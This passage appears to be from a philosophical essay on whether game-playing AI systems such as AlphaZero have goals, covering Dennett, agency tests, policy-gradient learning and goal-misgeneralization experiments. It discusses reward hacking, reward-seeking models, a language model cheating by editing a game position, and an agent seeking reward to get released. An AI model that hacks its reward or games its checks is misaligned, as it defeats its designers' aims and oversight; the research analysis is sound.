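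A related argument comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. Its central concept is intentionality, which *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines as aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs, for example, while an iceberg isn't about anything. A chess player's thoughts are about the board and her opponent. She sees the pieces, hears the clock and watches the other person's face. According to the argument, a computer has no body and contains only symbols and numbers that are not about anything, so it can only simulate playing. On this view, playing chess against a computer may be good practice but isn't a real game, much like hitting a tennis ball against a wall.

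This argument is circular because it relies on the premise that a computer's internal states are not about anything. AlphaZero's value estimate rises and falls with its prospects in the game, and the two sides disagree about whether that makes the estimate *about* the game. Calling the estimate merely computational doesn't settle the disagreement unless somebody has shown that computational states can never be about anything. The appeal to the body is weaker still, because people who play chess by post never see their opponents, and a paralysed player can ask someone else to move the pieces.

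A chess program also differs from a wall in that it selects the replies that are hardest to meet, while a wall returns a ball at whatever angle physics dictates, even if that makes the return easy to hit. An opponent who expects the program to try to win will therefore predict its moves far better than one who expects it to behave like a wall.

### Predicting a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of prediction the basis of a theory of mind. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Taking the physical stance means tracing the flow of energy through the machine, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. Taking the design stance means working through the program's instructions on the assumption that nothing breaks. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too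 complex for even their designers to predict this way, and that opponents did better to ask which move was most rational, given the rules and goals of chess and the computer's information. He called this the intentional stance, because it treats the computer as if it had beliefs and desires.

Dennett at first said only that people could explain and predict a chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, often when nothing else worked, and not that it really had them. He also said that a machine built only for chess had a "pinched and artificial" rationality. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) goes further and claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. The predictions need not be perfect. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and someone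 who can narrow the choice to those six already knows a lot.

One objection is that the strategy works on anything. Someone could explain why a lectern stays where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett answers that this explanation doesn't help people predict anything they didn't already know, while treating a chess computer as having beliefs and desires does. But this seems to make having beliefs depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett therefore imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without supposing that he wants anything. They would still miss a real pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways and the market would have responded in the same way. Chess has similar patterns, since a strong program finds another route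 to checkmate if its opponent blocks the first.

Dennett's theory makes it reasonable to say that AlphaZero has an aim, but leaves the content of that aim rather vague. He discusses a thermostat that senses temperature and switches a boiler on and off. Somebody could connect the same device to a water tank or a train to control depth or speed, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If it could also see people shivering, buy fuel and check the weatherstripping, it would be suited to hardly any other job, and the claim that it has beliefs about heat would be much stronger.

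In this respect, AlphaZero resembles the simple thermostat. Its network takes in a coded position and returns numbers, and it would work just as well if the codes stood for something else with the same structure as chess. One can say with some confidence that AlphaZero aims at final positions that score +1, but its connection to the world is too narrow to support the claim that it wants to win at chess as a person does.

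### Tests of goal-directed behaviour

Dennett's idea suggests experiments. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. These two probabilities swap if the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only one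 time in ten. Given a chance to learn about the change, a mouse that is after cheese will start to choose left, but one that runs right from habit will keep choosing right.

The method can also test whether an agent pursues an outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experimenter cuts the outcome off from everything it would normally lead to, then changes how actions bring it about. If the agent still adapts, it is pursuing the outcome itself. In chess, the experimenter would ensure that wins lead to nothing else, then change which positions count as wins. A player who wants to win for its own sake would learn the new winning positions, while a professional who plays only for money would have no reason to learn them.

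Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is generally not an agent by their definition, because it is frozen once training stops and cannot respond if its actions start to have different effects. The training process and the policy together do count as an agent, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. They treat thermostats the same way. If a heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues attribute agency to the process that makes the policy, much as Lantz attributed the playing to KataGo's developers, though their reasoning is unrelated to his.

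AlphaZero falls in between, because it searches ahead as it plays. Suppose someone changed the rules in its search so that delivering checkmate loses the game, but didn't retrain the network. The search would score nearby checkmates as losses and avoid them. Earlier in the game, when no checkmate was within the search's range, the network's old estimates would still favor the wrong moves. A language model can adapt further, because someone can explain the new rule to it in words and it can change its play without retraining.

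Goal-directedness may be a matter of degree. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure it by how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They assume the system chooses each action with probability proportional to *e*<sup>βU</sup>, where U is how well the action is expected to serve the goal and β is how consistently the system pursues it. They pick the β that gives the best predictions.

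Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the best prediction sets β to ln 2, which gives the right choice a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A move in Go, with about 250 options, could score up to ln 250, or roughly 5.5, so a long game can provide a great deal of evidence that the player is pursuing a goal.

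It is harder to tell which goal a program is pursuing than to tell that it is pursuing one. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the real goal fell, because reaching it became easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. When they had an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region and so looked as if it wanted only those. A chess program that usually wins in one way may similarly look as if it wants only that kind of win.

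They also proved that if a player's moves affect a prize only through the result of the game, the player will appear at least as goal-directed towards the result as towards the prize. The measure therefore can't show that a poker professional wants the money rather than the win, and a program's high score for winning doesn't show that winning is its terminal goal. To test whether it is, an experimenter has to separate winning from whatever it leads to, as in the test that Kenton and colleagues propose.

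### Agents that cannot cheat

None of these tests depends on whether the agent accepts any rules. When Dennett predicts a chess computer's moves, he treats the rules as constraints, along with the starting position. The rules are also constraints inside AlphaZero. Its network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero before it chooses. AlphaZero follows the rules because it can't make an illegal move, just as people walk around walls because they can't walk through them.

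Suits's cheat, trifler and spoilsport each reject something that a player accepts, but AlphaZero has no way to reject anything. It cannot make an illegal move or knock over the board. If Silver and colleagues had rewarded it for arranging the pieces in pretty patterns, it would make the same moves as a trifler. But it would not be a trifler, because a trifler knows that the aim is checkmate and ignores it, and the program would never have had that aim.

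A program's inability to make illegal moves doesn't by itself settle whether it is playing a game. Many chess websites also block illegal moves, and the people who use them are certainly playing chess. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to talk to, and who stays willingly although he couldn't leave if he tried. Similarly, a person can accept a rule she can't break.

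A better question is what the agent would do if the restriction disappeared. Suppose a fault on a chess website lets queens jump over pawns. Most people who noticed would say that the site was broken, and some would cheat. Now suppose that a programmer lets AlphaZero's search consider the same jumps. If jumping led to quicker checkmates, the search would very probably find them, and AlphaZero would jump whenever it helped, because nothing in the program represents a jump as cheating. This is good evidence that AlphaZero lacks the lusory attitude. But adapting to a new way of winning is also what Kenton and colleagues look for, so the same behaviour is evidence that AlphaZero has a goal.

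An agent can therefore lack the lusory attitude and still have goals. Suits's concert-goer Smith, who petitions against the rule that slows him down, is not playing a game, but he has a goal. An agent cannot have the lusory attitude without a goal, because accepting rules for the sake of an activity requires caring about the activity. Even if Lantz and Haugeland are right that AlphaZero doesn't play chess, the winning view of it could still be true. Their arguments count more strongly against the temporary-end view, because a program that cannot adopt or drop an aim cannot be a striving player.

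Engineers can let an agent break the rules and penalize it when it does. An agent trained this way may learn to make only legal moves. But it has learned that illegal moves are penalized, so it is more like a would-be thief who fears prison than a player who values the game.

Language models have many more options. A model that writes its moves as text can write an illegal one, and if it can run commands on the computer that stores the game, it may be able to edit the position. It has also been trained on the rules of chess and many stories about people breaking them. It can break the rules like Suits's cheat, aim for pretty patterns like his trifler, or refuse to continue like his spoilsport. Experiments can measure how often models break rules, but they need to separate cheating from mistakes, because a model that has lost track of its bishop may move it illegally by accident.

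A model that keeps to the rules might have the lusory attitude. But it may also keep to them because most of the games in its training text were legal, because its instructions tell it to play fairly, or because it expects a grader to punish cheating. An experimenter could adapt Suits's labyrinth example, in which only the person who wanted to solve the labyrinth turned down the helicopter, by offering to record the game as a win for the model, with no penalty, and seeing whether it chooses to play on. The model might still decline the offer only because it thinks the grader would prefer that, so the experimenter would also have to vary what the model believes about the grader.

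## What learning theory says about training on wins and losses

A program that starts from random play gets any goals it has from its training. The rule that turns wins and losses into changes in the program can be written in one line, but researchers disagree about what kind of agent it produces. Some expect it to produce agents that pursue reward, while others think reward shapes an agent's goals without becoming one of them.

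### The policy-gradient update

Many game-playing programs and language models learn by policy-gradient methods. After each game, the simplest version changes the policy like this:

θ ← θ + α R Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

The parameters θ are the numbers that make up the policy. The expression π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took at step t, given what it observed. The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and Σ<sub>t</sub> adds up these directions over all the steps of the game. R is the return, here +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The learning rate α is a small number that keeps any one game from changing the policy much.

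Suppose an agent chooses between two openings, A and B, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If the two openings start out equally likely, the log-odds are 0, and the gradient for choosing A is one minus A's probability, or 0.5. If α is 0.1 and the agent plays A and wins, the log-odds rise by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of A rises from 50% to just over 51%. A loss would have lowered it to just under 49%, and a draw would have left it unchanged.

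R appears in the formula only as a multiplier that sets the size and direction of the parameter update. The agent picked its opening before the game had a result, and it never needs to observe R afterwards. If the designers kept R in a file that the agent couldn't read, training would go the same way. The formula also doesn't include the agent's reasons. An agent that plays A because it expects to win and one that plays A because it likes the look of the position both become more likely to play A.

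AlphaZero learns by a different rule, but there too the results of games affect the network only by changing its parameters.

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as if the agent wanted reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes Sutton and Barto's statement that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This fairly describes the learning algorithm, whose updates tend to raise average reward, but the policy it produces may not be trying to increase reward.

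Abel and colleagues also discuss the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximizing total reward can represent any goal. They cite a 2023 proof that total reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. For example, scoring a chess win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 represents the preferences of a player who likes a guaranteed draw exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. The proof doesn't cover which goals training produces.

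### Turner's argument

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimize reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Such a chess program would prefer a loss recorded as +1 to a win recorded as 0.

Turner's main illustration is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led the person there, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone." If none of those thoughts was about reward, the person comes to like pizza and company rather than reward itself. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger too. Turner thinks reward can also create new ways of thinking, but that these won't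 automatically be about reward.

He also imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The robot eventually works out what the button does and could seize it, but its training has strengthened calculations about trash, not about buttons. If it thinks ahead, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it repeatedly would train the robot to press buttons instead, and less trash would reach the bin. Similarly, a chess player who loves winning might refuse a drug that would make her lose interest in chess.

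Proofs show that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these proofs depend on conditions real agents don't meet, such as trying every action in every situation. If people met those conditions, anyone for whom drugs were the most rewarding option would inevitably become an addict, even if the drugs were on the other side of the world.

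Another objection is that selecting agents for getting reward should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward.

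This last point also counts against the winning view. In ordinary chess training, winning always comes with reward, but so do many other things, and Turner's argument gives no reason to expect the agent to come to value winning in particular. The argument makes the reward view less likely and leaves the other four accounts about as likely as before.

Turner aimed his argument at methods in which the agent does not plan ahead. He thinks an idealized planner that calculated its future reward directly would probably optimize reward, but he does not expect this of a program that searches with a learned value estimate, as AlphaZero does. He originally thought an agent early in training was no more likely to think about reward than about the colour of the walls, but in 2025 he acknowledged that a language model can think about reward from the start, because of the text it had already been trained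 on. His argument is therefore strong for a chess network trained from nothing, but whether it holds for language models is mainly an empirical question.

An agent that exploits a flaw in its scoring isn't necessarily a counterexample to Turner, though people sometimes treat it as one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which means getting high reward by actions the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would get high reward and acting on the answer. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by repeatedly circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of what rewarded it. Meinke thinks current language models are mostly reward-seekers, though vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find that training made one open model a reward-seeker.

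### Which motives training favours

In Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, an agent can earn reward without wanting it. The model treats an agent as a mixture of motives and other patterns of thought, each with some influence on what the agent does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns more reward than the alternatives. Training can therefore strengthen a love of winning, or even a love of red objects, as long as the agent keeps earning reward by acting on it.

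In this model, agents with very different motives can earn the maximum reward. An agent may want reward itself, or it may seek reward as a means to something else, such as being released to the public. It may also have a set of narrower motives that together happen to earn full reward in every training situation. Which motives emerge depends partly on the agent's initial tendencies and on which motives are simplest for the network to represent.

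Evolutionary biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is proportional to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. One experiment used a very simple policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward and a trait that correlated with that quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. By the same reasoning, a preference for capturing pieces should spread early in chess training for as long as captures and wins are correlated, even though captures themselves earn no reward.

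A motive that helps in many situations also has more chances to grow than one that helps in few. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about what will earn reward and those where it doesn't. If the first kind makes up a fraction p of the attempts, the agent's average reward is

p × (average reward when it reasons about reward) + (1 − p) × (average reward when it doesn't).

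Training changes all three quantities, and what the agent learns in one task carries over to similar tasks. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough, because each task strengthens the general habit of working out what gets rewarded, while a trick that works in one task is reinforced little by the others. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to become dominant, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

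This result depends on assumptions that favour reward-seeking. In the version that produces the straight line, reasoning about reward helps from the beginning and carries over well to new tasks, while the alternative skills hardly carry over. The model also assumes that skill gained without thinking about reward is no use to an agent that does think about it, which *Physics of RL* calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One commenter objected that if reward-seeking relies on ordinary skill at the task, an agent may do better to improve that skill and skip the reasoning about reward.

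Turner had also allowed that training on a broad range of tasks might favour reward-seeking by strengthening thoughts about reward, since each narrower skill would get practice in only a few of the tasks. Most of this debate still rests on qualitative arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to help test these arguments by measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training.

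### A contest between two motives

A small calculation shows what kind of variety matters. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarizes the usual set-up, in which each motive has an expected reward in each type of task and well-rewarded behaviour strengthens the motive behind it. Suppose an agent has two motives, "win" and "get reward", and "win" is at first 1,000 times as likely to guide its behaviour. Each update shifts the log-odds between them by 0.1 times the difference in their average reward.

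If every task gives a reward of 1 for winning and both motives lead to equally good play, their rewards are equal, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however long training continues.

Now suppose that a fifth of the tasks reward keeping a beginner's game close. An agent acting on "win" beats the beginner easily and earns nothing, while one acting on "get reward" holds back and earns 1. The average reward across all tasks is 0.8 for "win" and 1 for "get reward", so the log-odds shift toward "get reward" by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per update. The initial gap of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, closes in about 345 updates. After another 345, "get reward" is ahead by 1,000 to 1.

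| Share of tasks that pay for a close game | Difference in average reward | Shift in log-odds per update | Updates until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 | About 6,900 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.02 | About 345 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.05 | About 138 |

A large head start makes little difference in this calculation. If "win" began a million to one ahead, the gap would only double, and a fifth of the tasks would close it in about 690 updates.

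The calculation assumes that "get reward" already exists in the agent, which is plausible for a language model but not for a chess network that has no input about reward. It also assumes that the agent can tell what each task rewards, and that thinking about reward doesn't reduce the reward it receives. If such thinking reduced reward by 0.01 per task, perhaps by using up time, training would weaken "get reward" whenever fewer than 1% of the tasks rewarded a close game.

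The steady shift of 0.1 times the difference also favors the rare motive. Under the basic policy-gradient formula, a motive that guides one attempt in 1,000 is rarely reinforced, so the average shift is about 1,000 times smaller at the start. If a fifth of the tasks reward a close game, reaching even odds would take roughly 51,000 updates instead of 345. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores such rich-get-richer effects, in which an agent's starting tendencies shape the result of training. The odds still move in the same direction, but a real training run might end long before they become even.

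The most important assumption is that the same odds apply to every task. If the agent can learn separate odds for separate situations, "win" may stay 1,000 to 1 ahead in ordinary contests and lose its lead only in games against beginners. Such an agent would pursue winning where the situation calls for it and something else elsewhere, as the temporary-end view predicts. If half of each shift in the beginners' games carried over to ordinary contests, "win" would take twice as long to lose its lead in those contests.

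Adding more contests doesn't help to separate the two motives. Chess, Go, racing and debate are very different activities, but if each one rewards the winner, trying to win and trying to get reward lead to the same reward in all of them. Separating the motives requires tasks where winning isn't what gets rewarded, or where thinking about reward makes the agent better at winning. Training on a hundred competitive games could therefore make an agent very good at competing and still leave open whether it values winning for its own sake or seeks reward.

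Even tasks that punish winning don't fully determine an agent's motive. In the example, an agent with the motive "win, except against beginners" would earn full reward, just like one that wants reward, so training would never change the relative odds of those two motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that training constrains an agent's motives less than its actions. Each new kind of task rules out some motives, but it is usually possible to describe another that fits all the tasks so far.

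### How a means could become an end

In the cases so far, the motives compete from the start of training. An agent might also begin by pursuing something as a means and later come to pursue it for its own sake, as Mill thought people did with money. Part of the mechanism is visible in how value estimates develop.

In temporal-difference learning, an agent adjusts its estimate for a situation s by comparing it with what happens next. If r is the reward it receives, s′ is the next situation and V is the value estimate, the error is

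δ = r + V(s′) − V(s).

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. At first the sound has a value of 0. The cheese brings a reward of 1, so the error is 1 and the value of the sound rises. If a light then regularly comes on before the sound, the light gains value too, because it leads to something that already has value.

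In chess, an agent that learned this way would first give high estimates to positions one move from checkmate, then to positions two moves away, and so on back towards the opening. AlphaZero instead labels every position with the game's final result, but its estimates end up similar. Winning the opponent's queen gets a high estimate because games in which it happens usually end in a win.

A high value estimate for capturing a queen doesn't by itself mean that the agent wants queens for their own sake. The estimate predicts winning, so further training would lower it if capturing queens stopped leading to wins. An agent whose training ended before that change would keep taking queens, as would an agent that wants them for their own sake. To tell the two apart, a test has to let the agent learn about the change.

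When AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, the program scores the result directly by the rules. Every other value in the search is a prediction of that score. This gives some support to the idea that the result is an end for the program and everything else is a means, although it is still unclear whether the end is winning at chess or just a score of +1.

De Font-Reaulx separates what teaches an agent from what it aims at, which fits Turner's argument, though the proposal concerns natural minds. Light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the light. In the same way, de Font-Reaulx argues, reward signals are evidence about how good things are, and an agent that understood this wouldn't cheat by producing the signals itself. On this account, a mind has estimates of how good various things are, all open to change by new evidence,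 rather than a fixed list of terminal goals. If that is right, even a devoted competitor's love of winning is a kind of estimate, and one might test how firmly the competitor holds it by showing that wins are worth less than they seemed.

An agent could also lose track of why it pursues something. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an agent that seeks reward only because reward serves some long-term goal. This agent has to check whether seeking reward still serves the goal, and stop when it doesn't. If seeking reward always serves the goal during training, the check never changes what the agent does and may gradually disappear. The agent would then seek reward for its own sake.

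The same reasoning applies to an agent that wins because winning earns reward. As long as nothing else ever earns more, the agent doesn't need to consider that winning is only a means. If considering this also takes time, training will tend to remove the step, leaving an agent that pursues winning directly. This is the clearest way, in theory, that training on games could teach an agent to value winning for its own sake. But it is speculative, since unused abilities may also survive training, and the agent would have to pursue reward in the first place.

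### What happens when a reward pays for means

Sometimes the designers themselves build the confusion between means and ends into the reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study how much damage this can do, using a hypothetical environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. There it can either stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

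With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full cycle lasts about 102 steps, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, the highest average any policy can achieve. Staying in the intermediate state forever earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. With these numbers, its value is about 18.6 higher than that of the common state. Suppose the designers' reward mixes nine parts true reward with one part value. The intermediate state then gives about 0.96 per step instead of −1, while going round the full cycle averages only about 0.21, so the agent's best policy is to stop one step short of the goal and stay there. In this example, a mixture with about 6% value is enough to cause the failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that any fixed proportion of value, however small,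 causes it if M is large enough and ε small enough.

The failure can occur only when the agent can't revisit the goal often but can linger at an intermediate step. Many games meet both conditions. In another group's experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent learned from a reward function fitted to human judgements. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely instead of going for the key.

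Human judgements produce this kind of error because people look ahead. A person shown two short clips of play will tend to prefer the one that ends at the top of the ladder, even if neither clip scores a point. The usual method of learning a reward assumes that people compare only what happens within the clips, so it treats the top of the ladder as good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the method can learn the value of each state in place of its reward. A better method would account for how both the rewards in a clip and the prospects at its end affect people's choices. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly, and their example shows that small errors can matter.

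Rewarding an agent for progress can go wrong, but the problem is avoidable. Researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a destination. It learned to circle the destination forever, because it earned reward each time it approached and lost none when it moved away. A method published in 1999 avoids this by subtracting as much reward for lost progress as it adds for progress made. If climbing a ladder earns 5 points, climbing down loses 5 and standing on the top rung earns nothing, so the agent can't gain by going up and down or by staying put.

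These results concern agents that score well on a flawed reward. They don't show that an agent trained only on the results of games will come to value good positions for their own sake. They do suggest that such an agent would reach a winning position and then prolong the game. But prolonging a won game is weak evidence that an agent values the position itself. AlphaZero gets the same reward for a quick checkmate as for a slow one, so an agent that cares only about the result has no reason to hurry.

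### Why the best reward may not be the goal

A designer may have good reasons to reward something other than the outcome she wants. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed choosing an agent's internal reward by searching over many possible reward functions and keeping the one whose agents best achieve the designer's goal. The chosen function often rewards steps toward the goal as well as the goal itself, because this helps agents learn faster.

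An animal that reproduces twice in its life would learn very little if having offspring were its only reward. Food rewards it every day, so it soon learns where to find food and leaves more offspring. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to win at chess but can let it play only 100 games might get more wins by also rewarding captures. AlphaZero played millions of games, so it could learn from the results alone. An agent with unlimited experience and perfect learning would gain nothing from the extra rewards, because rewarding the outcome alone would already lead it to the best policy.

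Something can therefore be an end for an agent but a means in the process that shaped it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the terminal goal of living things as surviving to replicate, a goal that operates across generations. Within a lifetime, a bacterium pursues instrumental goals such as keeping its acidity stable. But an animal may want food for its own sake even though hunger evolved because it helps animals reproduce. Likewise, an agent could like captures for their own sake even if its designer sees that liking as a means to winning.

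Internal rewards chosen in this way can fail when circumstances change. In an experiment that preceded *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), researchers gave agents a hand-designed reward for keeping their needs satisfied, along with an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to take the easy action and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned them more of the same reward. The 2026 paper replaced the hand-designed reward with one found by searching over twelve parameters for the settings that best served the task. Rewards for picking up and toggling objects tended to go with success. But when the researchers added a reset action that carried no penalty and had been absent during the search, the new reward did not protect against it. A liking for captures that helped an agent win every game in training could fail in the same way in a game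 where captures were easy and useless.

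## Experiments that separate winning from what went along with it

Winning, reward and many other things occur together in ordinary training, so researchers have to change a game to find out which of them an agent pursues. Most have done this with small agents in simple video games, where it is easy to move a coin or add some keys.

### A boat that never finished the race

The boat-racing agent that circled for targets instead of finishing was trained on the wrong reward from the start. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people take the aim of the game, CoastRunners, to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect racing well. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three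 targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps towards a goal, and notes that this reward made circling the best policy. The agent therefore did very well at what its training rewarded. The case shows that a score can differ from victory, but it provides almost no evidence about whether rewarding an agent for victory would make it value winning.

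### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is exactly right. Langosco and colleagues define it as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different one. They call the reward the designers wanted it to pursue the intended objective, and the one it appears to pursue the behavioural objective. An agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has a different problem, because it has lost its skill.

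The coin experiment uses the game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points, so getting the coin amounts to winning. The agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When it later ran past coins placed elsewhere, it still handled the obstacles competently, so it had kept its skill.

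A running agent will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so measuring how thoroughly it ignores coins requires a comparison. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared their trained agent with a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The program got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%. The trained agent's ability to avoid monsters and pits could easily explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have attracted their agent slightly.

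Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through and kept going every time. Yet its value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The part of the network that chose moves and the part that predicted reward had learned different proxies, so inferring the agent's goal from its value estimate would have given the wrong answer. Inferring AlphaZero's goals from its value estimate could also mislead, although AlphaZero's search uses that estimate to choose moves, while the coin agent used its own only for learning.

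Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more reliably.

### Corners, colours and keys

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. This is harder to explain as a fixed routine than running right, because every maze is different and the mouse has to find a route. Varying the cheese's position within a small region near the corner during training helped only partly, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

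In a second maze, which has no special location, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the agent could not have learned from its training.

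The experiment with keys and chests comes closest to Mill's miser, who first wants money for what it buys and later for itself. Opening a chest earned reward and used up a key, but picking up a key earned nothing. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return.

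The agent may have been following a policy that had always worked, even though it looks as if keys had changed from a means into an end. It had never met a surplus of keys, so it had no opportunity to learn that extra ones were worthless. It also sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. This suggests that it did not value the keys themselves, since it failed to distinguish them from pictures.

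### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition of goal misgeneralization, which also covers systems that don't learn from reward. A system meets the definition if, in a new setting, it could do the intended task but doesn't, and its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire.

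Shah and colleagues tested an agent that another group had built to learn from companions. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes from episode to episode. It loses reward for each wrong visit. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random.

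Unlike the coin agent, this one could see its own past reward. If it had wanted reward and understood the display, it would have stopped following and started to explore. The result is evidence against the view that this agent wanted reward, and also against the view that it wanted to complete the task. But every guide in its training had been good, so it may never have learned to use the display to judge a guide. Its designers never rewarded following, but they did train it to predict where the guide was, which may have made it pay unusual attention to the guide.

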